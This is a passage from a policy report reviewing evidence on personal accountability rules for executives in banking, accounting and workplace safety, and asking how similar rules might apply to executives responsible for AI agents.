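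In an earlier paper, *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, Hickman (2022) blamed "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" for limiting what the regime could achieve. The later interviewees were less concerned that regulators rarely punished anyone, except for the signal it sent. This makes sense if executives respond to knowing that a particular problem is theirs, not only to the threat of a fine.

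### Bank executives in Australia

In 2018, Australia introduced its own version for banks, the Banking Executive Accountability Regime, which the Financial Accountability Regime later replaced. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews of accountable executives and the people who reported to them, at 15 organisations. They found that executives felt more accountable and so managed risks more diligently.

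*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that committees became less prone to groupthink because their members knew an individual would have to answer for the decision. It also reports that senior managers consulted their risk and compliance staff more often and that directors found it easier to tell whom to question.

The bankers' response to a money-laundering scandal at Westpac is the most direct evidence for the deterrence argument. Westpac's chief executive and chairman left after the scandal broke in late 2019. Other banks then reviewed their own checks and spent more on them, and Canestrari-Soh reports that executives' fear of similar consequences led their banks to approve spending they might previously have refused. But the regulator had not yet brought a case under the new rules, and Canestrari-Soh warned that the effect might fade along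 with memories of the scandals.

The study has limits. Executives who describe their own diligence have an obvious reason to overstate it, and the banks were also under pressure from a royal commission into misconduct. Other banks might have checked their systems anyway after seeing what happened to Westpac.

### Signing the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify that their companies' filings contain no material misstatements, and that the executives have evaluated the companies' financial controls and told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses.

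Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices did not respond when executives certified their accounts. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). Another study found that investors did respond, and Coates and Srinivasan (2014) concluded in *SOX after Ten Years* that the two results could not be reconciled because the studies used different methods. A signature could make an executive check the figures more carefully even if investors learned nothing new from it.

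Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. Accounts seem to have become more reliable after 2002, but it is hard to show that the Act caused this. It applied to almost every large listed company at once, so researchers had no similar companies to compare them with. Investors and stock exchanges had also become stricter after the scandals.

Stronger evidence comes from section 404, which requires companies to report on their financial controls. Most companies must also have an auditor check those controls. Companies worth less than US$75 million did not have to comply at first, so Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below the limit. Those above it reported their earnings more conservatively. Their audit fees also rose by 86%, or about US$528,000 for the average company in the sample.

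This supports testing controls more than it supports personal accountability, because section 404 covers controls, not executives' signatures. A company that wanted safer AI agents might therefore gain more from an outside test than from its chief executive's signed promise that they are safe.

Executives may also improve the figures they have to sign for while causing problems elsewhere in the business. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies manipulated their accounts less but made more changes to the business itself to reach profit targets. For example, a company might cut useful research in December to make the year's profit look better.

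Later work casts doubt on this finding. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the original conclusions but found that the trends depended partly on how researchers designed the analysis. *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods* reports nearly the opposite pattern. Companies did less of both kinds of earnings management at first, but accounting manipulation eventually returned to its old level, which would make the improvement temporary if the result is right.

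### Workplace safety

Australian workplace safety laws also require officers personally to exercise due diligence to ensure that their company meets its safety obligations. This includes finding out about the main hazards and checking that staff have the means to deal with them.

The penalties for directors in Mallesons' digest do not show that workplaces became safer. Most states and territories introduced the current duty alongside other new safety laws, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the other changes. The law is more useful as a model of what to require of executives than as proof that such requirements work.

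### What executives lose when technology fails

The closest precedent for a failure involving an AI agent may be the British bank TSB's move of its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform malfunctioned immediately. All of the bank's branches and a large share of its 5.2 million customers had problems, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, told the board that the main supplier was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had not made sure TSB had enough evidence for this. It fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. An executive who relied on a developer's assurances about an AI agent could make the same mistake.

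The case shows that a regulator can hold an individual to account for a technical failure by identifying his job and the checks he should have made, without proving that he caused the fault. But the fine came about five years after the failure and was less than 0.2% of the £48.65 million that regulators fined the bank, so the damage to his reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than the money.

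Boards can act much faster. In September 2025, two months after hackers stole the data of about 5.7 million customers, Qantas announced that it had cut its executives' annual bonuses by 15 percentage points. The chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, lost A$250,000 but still earned about A$6.3 million for the year. A cut of that size is a public rebuke, but it would do little to deter an executive who stood to gain more by launching something early.

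### Who really pays?

Companies commonly promise to cover their officers' legal costs and liabilities (an indemnity). They also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which reimburses the company for what it pays under the indemnity, and pays the officer directly when the company can't, for example because it is insolvent.

Australian law limits how far a company can indemnify or insure its officers. A company cannot indemnify an officer against a civil penalty under the Corporations Act, so Star could not have paid Bekier's A$700,000 penalty for him. Nor can a company buy insurance for an officer's wilful breach of duty, except for legal costs. It can insure officers against claims of carelessness, but whether the policy would pay a penalty depends on its wording and on what the law lets insurers cover. New South Wales went further in 2020 and banned insurance against workplace safety fines.

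Insurance weakens the threat of being sued for damages much more than the threat of losing a career, because no insurance policy can restore a lost job or lift a ban. It may even encourage companies to prevent harm, if insurers ask how they test their agents and charge careless companies more. But the company normally pays the premium, so the executive may hardly notice the higher price.

Insurers do react when they think directors face more risk. One study that Coates and Srinivasan review found that the median premium rose by more than 150% between 2001 and 2004, although the sample was small. Lawsuits against independent directors jumped in 2002 but soon fell back to their earlier level.

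Some insurers have begun to exclude claims related to AI from their coverage. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, wrote optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general business liability policies from January 2026. The existence of these clauses does not show how many companies have accepted them.

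If such insurance exclusions became common, executives would have more to lose from a careless decision about an agent. People harmed by that decision could be worse off, because an uninsured executive may not have enough money to pay them. Good executives might also refuse to take charge of agents.

### The costs of personal accountability

Paperwork is the best-documented drawback of personal accountability. In the Australian study, bankers complained most often about having to record the reasonable steps they had taken. In *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024), some of the British interviewees described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk to protect themselves. A record of why an executive approved an AI agent may still help investigators if it lists the tests and the doubts, but not if a lawyer wrote it afterwards to make the decision look careful.

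The British government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to remove from legislation the duty to certify less senior staff every year. Most respondents to the consultation favoured the change, though many were firms that would save money. Large firms reported carrying out thousands of these assessments, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality.

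The government intends to keep senior managers accountable, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) still describes the regime as widely credited with making firms safer. But if a company names a human owner for every agent, an annual form confirming that 900 agents have suitable owners could easily become a formality, as the certificates did.

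Evidence of excessive caution is weaker. Two studies found that American companies invested less or took fewer risks after Sarbanes-Oxley than companies in Britain or Canada. But Albuquerque and Zhu found that investment fell similarly at small companies above and below the section 404 limit, and that the decline had begun by 1999, three years before the Act. The rules are also meant to cause some caution, such as when a bank delays an AI agent because nobody has tested it on customers in financial trouble.

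Some evidence suggests that companies use chief executives as scapegoats. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. Those just below the section 404 limit, which were exempt, replaced their chief executives more often than those just above it. There was no such difference for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. The researchers concluded that the extra dismissals were mainly symbolic. A company whose agent had harmed customers might similarly dismiss a well-known executive and leave the faulty approval process in place.

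Critics' fear that good candidates would refuse senior jobs now looks exaggerated. When the British regime began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts and others were playing down their own importance. But most firms in the official evaluation said the regime had not stopped them from recruiting the people they needed, and Hickman and Brener found no support for reports that candidates were demanding "danger money".

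One exception was recruitment from information technology and digital services. Some people told the Prudential Regulation Authority that this was difficult, partly because those skills were in demand everywhere and partly because people outside finance were unfamiliar with the regime. Companies that want technically capable executives to answer for their AI agents may have the same difficulty.

### How much of this applies to AI agents?

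Banks are unusually well suited to personal accountability because regulators question them regularly, they have written descriptions of who is in charge of what, and they pay large bonuses that they can withhold. Most companies that use AI agents have no such regulator. A retailer could adopt Bayer Rosmarin's rule, but nobody outside the company would check whether it followed the rule.

AI agents' failures are also harder to trace than accounting or safety failures. An auditor can compare a company's accounts with its invoices and bank statements, and a safety inspector can examine a machine with a missing guard. An agent's mistake may have several causes at once, and few of the Australian technology leaders and engineers surveyed could follow their AI applications from end to end. If nobody can tell whether an executive's decision contributed to the harm, careful and careless executives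 may face the same consequences, so neither has much reason to take care.

The TSB case suggests a way around this. A company or regulator can judge executives on precautions that are easy to verify, such as whether they tested the agent, limited its permissions, kept its logs and acted on warnings. Working out exactly why the agent failed then matters less, and executives are judged on things they can control, although they may neglect whatever isn't on the list.

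Companies don't have to wait for legislation. Sheedy, in *Before the horse has bolted*, argues that any organisation could give executives clear individual responsibilities, hold back more of their bonuses and cancel the unpaid part if things go wrong. Holding back bonuses would suit AI agents because some faults take a long time to appear. If the airline in the earlier example held back the executive's A$50,000 for three years, she could still lose it over a fault discovered in the second year. She would have less reason to rush the launch, especially if the airline also paid the bonus when testing justified a delay.

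Governments could also produce better evidence than they did for banks. If Australia required companies with more than 1,000 employees to name an executive accountable for their AI agents two years before smaller ones had to, researchers could compare companies on either side of the limit. They would need to use independent checks to count wrongful refusals, mistaken payments and data leaks, because companies with an accountable executive might look harder for these problems and report more of them.
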